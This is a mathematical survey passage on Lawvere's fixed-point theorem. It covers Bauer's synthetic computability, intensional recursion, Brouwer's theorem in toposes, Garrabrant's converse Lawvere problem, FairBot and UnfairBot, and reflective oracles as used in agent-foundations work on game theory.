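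The theorem now yields fixed points of recursive definitions. For example, let g(X) consist of 0 and every x + 2 with x in X. The only fixed point of g is the set of even numbers. When a map has several fixed points, this coding gives the smallest. For the identity, which fixes every set, the resulting fixed point app(a)(a) is empty. Here a is the set of all ⟨n, m⟩ with m in app(Eₙ)(Eₙ). Suppose some m belonged to app(a)(a), and choose the smallest n with Eₙ contained in a and ⟨n, m⟩ in a. Since ⟨n, m⟩ is in a, Eₙ contains some ⟨k, m⟩ with E_k contained in Eₙ. Elements of Eₙ are smaller than n, so k is smaller than n. But E_k is contained in a and ⟨k, m⟩ is in a, which contradicts the choice of n.

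### Axioms that make room for fixed points

The powerset model restricts the maps from outside. Andrej Bauer instead changes the logic, so that the sets themselves have fewer functions between them.

Classical sets have no nontrivial instances because, if Y has two distinct elements y₀ and y₁, the map that sends y₀ to y₁ and everything else to y₀ has no fixed point. Defining this map requires every y to be either equal to y₀ or not, which the law of excluded middle guarantees but constructive logic doesn't. Dropping excluded middle is not enough to produce examples, because any example constructed without it would also be an example in classical mathematics, where there are none. As Bauer (2026) puts it in *Classically laughable theorems*, we need axioms that contradict classical mathematics.

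Bauer (2017), in *On fixed-point theorems in synthetic computability*, adds three axioms to constructive logic:

- Countable choice: if for every natural number n there is something related to n in a given way, some sequence picks one such thing for each n.
- Markov's principle: a binary sequence that is not all 0s contains a 1.
- The enumeration axiom: there are countably many countable subsets of the natural numbers.

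The enumeration axiom is false classically, because every set of natural numbers is countable and Cantor's theorem shows that there are uncountably many such sets. But all three axioms hold in Martin Hyland's effective topos, where every map between sets of coded objects is computable. There, a set of numbers is countable when a program can list its elements, and the enumeration axiom holds because one program can list all such programs.

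In the lecture *Synthetic mathematics with an excursion into computability theory*, Bauer (2021) applies Lawvere's theorem to the set S of truth values of statements of the form "this binary sequence contains a 1". Such statements are semidecidable, meaning that a search will confirm any that are true. A map from ℕ to S corresponds to a countable subset of ℕ, so the enumeration axiom provides a surjection from ℕ onto S^ℕ. By Lawvere's theorem, every map from S to S therefore has a fixed point, although S contains both true and false. Negation is not a counterexample because it doesn't map S to S, since no search can confirm in general that a sequence contains no 1. Excluded middle would make S equal to {true, false}, where negation is a map without a fixed point, so excluded middle contradicts the lecture's axioms.

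Rice's theorem now has a short proof. Suppose every map from A to A has a fixed point, and let f be any map from A to {0, 1}. Given x and y in A, define g(z) to be x if f(z) = f(y), and y otherwise. This is well defined because equality in {0, 1} is decidable. Let u be a fixed point of g. If f(u) = f(y), then u = x, so f(x) = f(y). If not, then u = y, so f(u) = f(y), a contradiction. Hence f is constant. The set of countable subsets of ℕ also has the fixed-point property, so every map from it to {0, 1} is constant. In the effective topos, this means that no program can decide a nontrivial property of a countable subset of ℕ from a program that lists its elements. *Parametric Church's Thesis* (2021) points out that the statement is trivial in classical set theory, for the same reason as Lawvere's theorem.

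Bauer finds many more instances among partial orders. He considers orders that have a least element, have suprema of all increasing sequences, and are generated by a countable set through these suprema. Under his axioms, every such order D is countable. The sequences in D form another such order, so they are also countable, and there is a surjection from ℕ onto D^ℕ. Every map from D to D therefore has a fixed point. The least element is essential, because ℕ ordered by equality has the other properties but its successor function has no fixed point.

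An older theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski gives least fixed points, but only for continuous maps. Bauer combines the two by proving that all maps into suitable orders are continuous, a synthetic form of a theorem of John Myhill and John Shepherdson. His proof depends on another generalization of Lawvere's theorem.

### Multi-valued maps and the recursion theorem

A multi-valued map f from A to A assigns to each x in A a subset f(x) of A with at least one element. A fixed point of f is an x that belongs to f(x).

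**Recursion theorem (Bauer).** If there is a surjection from ℕ onto A^ℕ, then every multi-valued map from A to A has a fixed point.

For each n, the set f(e(n)(n)) has an element. By countable choice there is a sequence c with c(n) in f(e(n)(n)) for every n. Since e is surjective, c = e(k) for some k. Then e(k)(k) = c(k) belongs to f(e(k)(k)).

This repairs the gap that Higuchi found in Yanofsky's derivation of the recursion theorem for programs. The transformation h of programs doesn't define a map on functions, but it does define a multi-valued one. Let A be the set of partial computable functions, let φₙ be the function that program n computes, and for a function u put

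f(u) = all φ_h(n) for which φₙ = u.

Every u in A has a program, so f(u) has an element. The surjection onto A^ℕ exists because a sequence of partial functions is a partial function of two variables, and programs enumerate such functions. The theorem gives a u with u ∈ f(u), so there is an n with φₙ = u = φ_h(n). Programs n and h(n) therefore compute the same function, which proves Kleene's theorem.

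The fixed point here merely exists, but in the effective topos mere existence has computational content. Bauer explains that a constructive proof that every map g has a fixed point translates into a program that turns any code of g into a code of a fixed point. Two codes of the same g may lead to different fixed points, so the program need not define a map from A^A to A.

### Code and behaviour

A program that can inspect its own source needs more than a fixed point among functions. Kavvos (2017), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, keeps codes and behaviours apart in the category itself. An ordinary fixed point satisfies y = g(y), where g depends only on what y does. An intensional fixed point satisfies

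y = f(code of y),

where f takes a code as its input and may distinguish codes with the same behaviour. Kavvos models the passage to codes with what he calls an exposure, an operation that respects identities and composition like a functor but need not send equal maps to equal maps.

Such a fixed point arises from a diagonal calculation on programs. Let f(c, x) be computable, where c is a code. For each code c, let D(c) be the code of a program that on input x runs program c on (c, x). Let e be the code of a program that on input (c, x) computes f(D(c), x), and put p = D(e). On input x, program p runs e on (e, x), so it outputs f(D(e), x) = f(p, x). If f(c, x) is the length of c, then p outputs the length of its own source. No map on behaviours could specify this, because programs of different lengths can compute the same function.

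This is Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem. His first recursion theorem concerns equations between functions rather than codes, and Kavvos compares it with earlier work by Philip Mulry. Mulry treated an enumeration of the partial computable functions as a point-surjective map, and observed that Lawvere's theorem then corresponds to a limited form of the first theorem. Bauer's multi-valued maps also handle operations that depend on codes, but his conclusion is about the resulting function. An intensional fixed point also includes the code to which f is applied.

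### Fixed points that depend discontinuously on the map

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous map from a closed ball or a cube [0, 1]ⁿ to itself has a fixed point. In *The Countable Reals*, Bauer and Hanson (2024) construct a topos in which Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's. They start from a sequence of reals due to Joseph Miller. The sequence contains every real in [0, 1] that a program can compute from it, provided the result is the same however the sequence is represented. In the resulting topos, ℕ maps onto [0, 1] and onto the Hilbert cube [0, 1]^ℕ. Lawvere's theorem with A = ℕ and Y = [0, 1] then shows that every map from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. The same argument applies to Y = [0, 1]ⁿ and Y = [0, 1]^ℕ, because the sequences in Y again form a Hilbert cube.

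Cantor's nested-interval proof that the reals are uncountable doesn't apply in this topos. The proof repeatedly chooses a smaller interval that avoids the next real on the list, and making all these choices requires either excluded middle or countable choice, both of which fail here. Binary sequences are still uncountable, since the diagonal proof is constructive, but without further axioms we can't show that every real has a binary expansion.

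The surjection yields only truncated existence of fixed points. A section would yield a map that selects a fixed point for each g, but no such map can be continuous for maps g from [0, 1] to itself. Where every map is continuous, a conclusion stronger than truncated existence therefore requires some way to express a discontinuous dependence on g.

The flat modality, written ♭, is one. For a topological space X, ♭X is the space with the same points and the discrete topology, in which every set is open. Every function from ♭X to another space is continuous, so a map from ♭X to Y is an arbitrary function from X to Y, and Michael Shulman calls such maps crisp. More generally, Roberts requires only an operation ♭ on the category with a natural map from ♭X to X. He assumes a map idx from ♭(Y^Y) to A such that

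F(idx(g), x) = g(F(x, x)),

and shows that fix(g) = F(idx(g), idx(g)) is a fixed point of g. The proof is the usual substitution, but fix is now a map from ♭(Y^Y) to Y, so the fixed point may jump when g changes slightly. If ♭ leaves every object unchanged, we get the earlier uniform version back. A crisp section from ♭(Y^A) to A is enough to construct idx. Roberts suggests thinking of an element of ♭X as an element of X that an oracle has supplied.

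Roberts took the idea from Shulman's proof of Brouwer's theorem in real-cohesive homotopy type theory, a type theory whose types carry topological structure. The fixed point is a crisp function of the map there too. But Roberts does not claim to unify the two theorems, and their proofs have little in common. Shulman adapts the classical argument from algebraic topology: if a map from the disc to itself had no fixed point, we could use it to retract the disc continuously onto its boundary circle. That argument uses no table and has no counterpart to a representing row.

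## The converse problem and its use in agent foundations

An object has the fixed-point property if every map from it to itself has a fixed point. By Lawvere's theorem, an object has this property if a suitable table exists for it. The converse problem is whether such a table exists for every object with the property.

### Retracts of reflexive objects

An object Y is a retract of X if there are maps s from Y to X and r from X to Y such that r after s is the identity. If X has the fixed-point property, so does Y. Given g from Y to Y, the map s ∘ g ∘ r has a fixed point x in X, and then r(x) is a fixed point of g:

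g(r(x)) = r(s(g(r(x)))) = r(x).

Soto-Andrade and Varela (1984), in *Self-reference and fixed points*, conjectured that every structure with the fixed-point property is a retract of a reflexive object and inherits the property from it. They proved this for partial orders in which every chain has a supremum, with maps that preserve these suprema. For example, the order 0 < 1 is a retract of the collection of all sets of natural numbers, ordered by inclusion. The section s sends 0 to the empty set and 1 to {0}, and the retraction r sends a set to 1 if it contains 0 and to 0 otherwise.

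The conjecture fails if we allow all order-preserving maps, and the order 2 = {0 < 1} is a counterexample. Every order-preserving map from 2 to itself has a fixed point, but 2 is not a retract of any reflexive X. If it were, there would be order-preserving maps s from 2 to X and r from X to 2 with r ∘ s the identity. For any order-preserving map q from X to 2, the map s ∘ q is a row of the map from X onto X^X, and composing that row with r gives q. Composing every row with r would therefore give an order-preserving map from X onto 2^X, but Trimble proves in *Cantor's theorem for posets* that no partial order X has one.

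### Agents as points, policies as rows

In agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents that reason about themselves and each other, the converse problem first arose in the case Y = [0,1]. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, first posted in March 2017, Garrabrant (2018) asked whether some topological space X has a continuous surjection onto [0,1]^X. He later called such a space a converse Lawvere space.

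The points of X are agents. Each agent makes an observation and then takes one of two actions, possibly at random, so its policy is a function from observations to the probability of taking the first action. If an agent observes only one other agent, its policy is a function from X to [0,1]. The map f sends each agent to its policy. Garrabrant wants f to be continuous, so that a small change in an agent makes a small change in its policy, and surjective, so that each continuous policy belongs to some agent. An equivalent condition, which needs no topology on [0,1]^X, is that there is a continuous function F from X × X to [0,1] such that every continuous function from X to [0,1] equals F(x, ·) for some x in X.

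He also hoped to unify two families of theorems. Lawvere's theorem yields Gödel's and Löb's theorems and results on cooperation between programs that read each other's source code. Brouwer's theorem and its relatives yield Nash equilibria and reflective oracles, discussed below. A converse Lawvere space would make the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem an instance of Lawvere's. The usual diagonal argument cannot show that no such space exists, because it needs a map from [0,1] to itself without a fixed point.

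A commenter on *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* objected to the continuity requirement. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two coins match. Against an opponent who shows heads with probability p, that player should always show heads if p > 1/2 and always show tails if p < 1/2. This policy is discontinuous at p = 1/2, so no agent in X implements it. The objection is fair, but it applies more to the model of agents than to the mathematical question.

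### Spaces that cannot work

Replacing [0,1] with a circle makes the problem impossible, since a rotation of the circle has no fixed point. Garrabrant suggests checking proposed constructions against this case, because any construction that would work equally well for the circle must be wrong.

No infinite compact Hausdorff space X works either. Such a space contains infinitely many disjoint nonempty open sets, and for each one, some continuous function reaches 1 inside the set and is 0 outside it. Any two of these functions differ by 1 somewhere, so no subsequence converges uniformly. Therefore [0,1]^X is not compact and cannot be a continuous image of the compact space X.

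David Simmons excluded several more classes in comments on Garrabrant's post, and Alex Mennen wrote up the proofs. Suppose first that X is a metric space and that the table and all the policies must be uniformly continuous. Then there is a δ > 0 such that moving x by less than δ changes F(a, x) by less than 1/2, whatever a is. If X has two distinct points x and y closer than δ, the policy

g(z) = min(1, d(z, y)/d(x, y))

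is uniformly continuous and differs by 1 between x and y, so it is not a row. If there are no such points, every function on X is uniformly continuous and Cantor's theorem applies. (Simmons's own construction uses an infinite sequence of pairs, but here one pair is enough.)

The sequence is necessary when functions need only be uniformly continuous on bounded sets, because δ can then shrink as a moves away from a chosen centre. Simmons picks the nth pair close enough together to exclude every row whose index lies within distance n of the centre. This version also excludes every locally compact Polish space, that is, every locally compact separable space whose topology comes from a complete metric. We can choose the metric so that closed bounded sets are compact, which makes every continuous function uniformly continuous on bounded sets.

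Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, first proposed a countable collection of open intervals as X, then found that no manifold works. Manifolds are locally compact Polish spaces, so Simmons's result covers them too, but Armstrong's argument also excludes spaces such as the rational numbers. Suppose X is a metric space that is a union of countably many compact sets. If X is discrete, Cantor's theorem applies. Otherwise X contains a sequence converging to a point not in the sequence. Let K be the sequence together with its limit. Every continuous function on K extends to X, so a continuous surjection from X onto [0,1]^X would give one onto [0,1]^K. Then [0,1]^K would be a countable union of compact sets, each with empty interior because functions on K can vary at points arbitrarily far along the sequence. But [0,1]^K is a complete metric space, so by the Baire category theorem it cannot be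 a countable union of such sets.

### Why the surjection has no continuous section

Garrabrant originally asked for a homeomorphism (a continuous bijection with a continuous inverse) between X and [0,1]^X. Sam Eisenstat ruled this out by showing that it would give a continuous way to choose a fixed point for each continuous map from [0,1] to itself, which is impossible.

Szymik (2012), in *Homotopies and the universal fixed point property*, gives an explicit family of maps for which no continuous choice is possible. For t between 0 and 2, define f_t from [0,3] to itself by

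- f_t(x) = 1 if x ≤ t,
- f_t(x) = x − t + 1 if t ≤ x ≤ t + 1,
- f_t(x) = 2 if x ≥ t + 1.

(The paper prints x in the middle line, which would make the maps discontinuous. The formula here has the fixed points that Szymik lists.) The only fixed point is 2 for t < 1 and 1 for t > 1, while at t = 1 every point from 1 to 2 is fixed. So any choice of a fixed point for each t must jump from 2 to 1 as t passes 1, although f_t changes continuously. Rescaling [0,3] to [0,1] gives the same result for [0,1].

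The version of Lawvere's theorem with a section implies that a continuous section of f would give a continuous choice of fixed points, which is impossible. So even if a converse Lawvere space exists, there is no continuous way to find an agent that implements a given policy.

This also settles the conjecture of Soto-Andrade and Varela for [0,1] among topological spaces, at least if the map from a reflexive object X onto X^X must have a continuous section lam, as it does in the lambda calculus. If [0,1] were a retract of such an X, with inclusion s from [0,1] to X, then sending q to lam(s ∘ q) would be a continuous section of the map from X onto [0,1]^X. A map from X onto X^X without a continuous section might still exist, and it would solve Garrabrant's problem if [0,1] were a retract of X.

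### McCallum's preprint

McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, gives incorrect proofs of two claims: that no converse Lawvere space exists, and that Brouwer's theorem still follows from a version of Lawvere's theorem in which the space of agents has two topologies.

The positive claim uses two spaces, A′ and A″, whose points are the sequences of 0s and 1s of length ω₁, the first uncountable ordinal. A basic open set fixes finitely many entries in A″ and a countable initial segment in A′. A″ is compact, and A′ has more open sets. McCallum wants a continuous surjection g from A′ onto X^{A″} for every X in a class that includes [0,1] and all other closed balls.

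His Theorem 1.1 assumes that every map from A′ to X that depends continuously on g(x) and on x as a point of A″ is also continuous on A″. Higuchi points out that this does not follow from the existence of a continuous surjection. For X = [0,1], the assumption contradicts the surjectivity of g. Given any continuous q from A″ to [0,1], the assumption implies that the map sending x to the largest difference between g(x) and q is continuous on A″. Since this holds for every q, g is also continuous on A″. The image of g is then compact, but [0,1]^{A″} is not, because A″ is an infinite compact Hausdorff space.

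The proof of Theorem 1.1 needs only that the diagonal d(x) = g(x)(x) is continuous on A″, so that its composite with a map from X to X has a representing row. Theorem 2.1 asserts, without a detailed proof, that for each open U in X the set of x with g(x)(y) in U *for some y* is open in both topologies. This condition does not concern the diagonal, so it does not establish that d is continuous.

When X = [0,1], d cannot be continuous. If it were, there would be a set C, both open and closed in A″, that contains every x with d(x) ≥ 0.6 and no x with d(x) ≤ 0.4, because A″ is compact and has a base of sets that are both open and closed. Let m be 0 on C and 1 elsewhere. Then m is continuous and differs from d at every point. But g is surjective, so m = g(a) for some a, and m(a) = g(a)(a) = d(a), a contradiction. This is Cantor's argument again, since A″ has enough continuous two-valued functions.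 The same argument shows that the irrational numbers are not a converse Lawvere space. Simmons's theorem does not settle this case because the irrationals are Polish but not locally compact.

The nonexistence proof, Theorem 3.1, goes as follows.

1. Suppose that A has a continuous surjection q onto [0,1]^A. Methods from set theory replace A and q with a copy that appears at a countable stage of a construction from the real numbers.
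2. A single real r encodes enough information to construct every continuous map from [0,1] to itself that matters for this copy.
3. Choose a model S of arithmetic that contains this information and satisfies RCA₀, an axiom system for roughly computable mathematics, but not WKL₀, which adds a compactness principle.
4. Brouwer's theorem is equivalent to WKL₀ over RCA₀, so some continuous map from [0,1] to itself in S has no fixed point there.
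5. Lawvere's proof is constructive, so q should provide a fixed point in S, a contradiction.

Step 4 fails because the equivalence needs dimension two or more. Bauer and Hanson cite a result of Orevkov which implies that, in the effective topos, some continuous map from the square to itself moves every point by a positive distance. No such map exists in dimension one, where RCA₀ suffices to prove that every continuous map k from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. If k fixes some rational number, we are done. Otherwise k(x) − x is nonzero at every rational x, so we can compute its sign at each midpoint and find a fixed point by bisection.

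Higuchi's survey comes closest to a published review of the preprint, but it does not reproduce the topological proofs. Web and preprint searches found no journal version, correction or later solution for topological spaces, so Garrabrant's problem appears to be open.

### FairBot and UnfairBot

Garrabrant (2017), in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, posed the stronger problem of whether some X has a ubiquitous map to [0,1]^X. A continuous map f from X to Y is ubiquitous if for every continuous map g from X to Y there is an x with f(x) = g(x). Taking g to be constant shows that a ubiquitous map is surjective.

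Suppose it does, and let F(A, B) be the probability that agent A cooperates with agent B in a prisoner's dilemma. A's utility is 2F(B, A) − F(A, B), so cooperating costs A one unit and gives B two. If f is merely surjective, then for each A there is an agent A′ that treats every B as B treats A. Garrabrant wanted A′ to be A itself. For each B, let g(B) be the policy that sends A to F(A, B). The map g is continuous, so by ubiquity there is an agent FB, called FairBot, with f(FB) = g(FB). That is,

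F(FB, A) = F(A, FB) for every A.

FairBot cooperates with each opponent exactly as often as that opponent cooperates with it. Using 1 − F(A, B) in place of F(A, B) gives UnfairBot, UB, with

F(UB, A) = 1 − F(A, UB) for every A.

When FairBot meets UnfairBot, let p = F(FB, UB) and q = F(UB, FB). FairBot's equation gives p = q and UnfairBot's gives q = 1 − p, so p = q = 1/2, and each agent has an expected utility of 1/2. If agents had to cooperate or defect outright, these equations would have no solution. When FairBot plays itself, its equation becomes F(FB, FB) = F(FB, FB), which holds for any probability, so fairness in this sense does not guarantee that two FairBots cooperate.

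### Reflective oracles

Garrabrant remarked that reflective oracles already provide a true FairBot. In *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017), Sam Eisenstat proved versions of both converse properties that replace continuity with computability.

A probabilistic oracle O answers each query 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, independently each time. Programs may flip coins and query O. The oracle is reflective if, for every program i, input n and rational p between 0 and 1,

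- O(i, n, p) answers 1 with certainty if program i outputs 1 on n with probability greater than p, and
- O(i, n, p) answers 0 with certainty if the probability that program i does *not* output 0 on n is less than p.

Otherwise the oracle may randomize. Consider a program that asks O whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If that probability were above 1/2, O would answer 1 and the program would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, O would answer 0 and the program would always output 1. So the probability is exactly 1/2, and O answers this query with 0 or 1 with equal probability.

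**Totalizing lemma (Eisenstat).** A computable function τ turns any program i into a program τ(i) that, on every input, outputs 0 or 1 with probability 1 and outputs each with at least the probability that i does.

To prove it, let τ(i) run a binary search on input n, starting with [0,1]. At each step it queries O(i, n, r), where r is the midpoint of the current interval, and flips a fair coin. On heads it outputs the oracle's answer and stops. On tails it continues with the upper half of the interval if the answer was 1, or the lower half if it was 0. It stops with probability 1, because each step has an even chance of being the last.

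For a fixed sequence of oracle answers, when the search reaches [u, v], it has already output 1 with probability u and 0 with probability 1 − v. The intervals shrink to a point w, so τ(i) outputs 1 with probability w given these answers. An answer of 0 at r is possible only if i outputs 1 with probability at most r, so w is at least the probability that i outputs 1. Similarly, an answer of 1 at r is possible only if i outputs 0 with probability at most 1 − r, so 1 − w is at least the probability that i outputs 0. Averaging over the answer sequences proves the lemma.

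Now let F(i, n) be the probability that τ(i) outputs 1 on n. A function g from ℕ to [0,1] is O-computable if there is a program i that, for every n, outputs 1 on n with probability g(n) and 0 with probability 1 − g(n). By the lemma, F(i, n) ≥ g(n) and 1 − F(i, n) ≥ 1 − g(n), so F(i, n) = g(n). Every O-computable function is therefore a row of F, and F is O-computable. Ordinary computability has no such table of total functions, because F(n, n) + 1 would be computable but would not be a row. Here the values must stay in [0,1], and the function 1 − F(n, n) is a row of F whose diagonal entry is 1/2.

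The table also has the ubiquitous property. Let E be any O-computable table. The recursion theorem gives a program i that outputs 1 on n with probability E(i, n) and 0 otherwise, so F(i, n) = E(i, n) for every n. If E(i, n) = F(n, i), then program i is FairBot.

Eisenstat uses the first of these results to recover Brouwer's theorem in every finite dimension. Given a continuous map h from a cube to itself, he encodes h in an ordinary oracle, constructs a reflective oracle that can also query it, and applies Lawvere's argument to h. He acknowledges that this is circular, since the proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem, a generalization of Brouwer's. The same circularity arises with the topos of Bauer and Hanson, where ℕ maps onto [0,1]^ℕ, because constructing Miller's sequence also requires a generalization of Kakutani's theorem. Eisenstat expected that his result could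 be restated in a cartesian closed category, perhaps something like an effective topos, but left this for future work. Bauer and Hanson's topos has the kind of surjection he wanted but does not use reflective oracles.

### What agent foundations has used

In 2018, the AI Alignment Forum sequence *Fixed Points*, which has about thirty exercises, reprinted Garrabrant's two problems and Eisenstat's answer. Later work has used reflective oracles, and no converse Lawvere space was available. Searches on the converse problem found no application of Roberts's substructural theorems in agent foundations, but they did not cover citations of his paper.

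The main application of reflective oracles is the grain of truth problem in game theory. Players who learn about each other by Bayesian updating need to assign positive probability to what the others do. This is difficult when they are all reasoning about each other, because a player's best policy may be too complex for the others to have considered. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) addresses this with reflective oracles, and proves that at least one is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to its answers. Reflective oracles are not computable, and no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle.

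*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. It builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment. Reflective oracles let the agents also consider worlds that contain other agents of the same kind, and the paper proves that the resulting beliefs have a grain of truth. Since such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about similar agents, it can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma.

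These results require all the agents to use the same reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls this assumption critical and hard to justify, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It also observes that every probability measure is computable from some reflective oracle, so not all reflective oracles are limit computable. Every row of Eisenstat's table likewise uses the same O, and his theorem provides no row for an opponent whose policy depends on a different oracle and is not O-computable.
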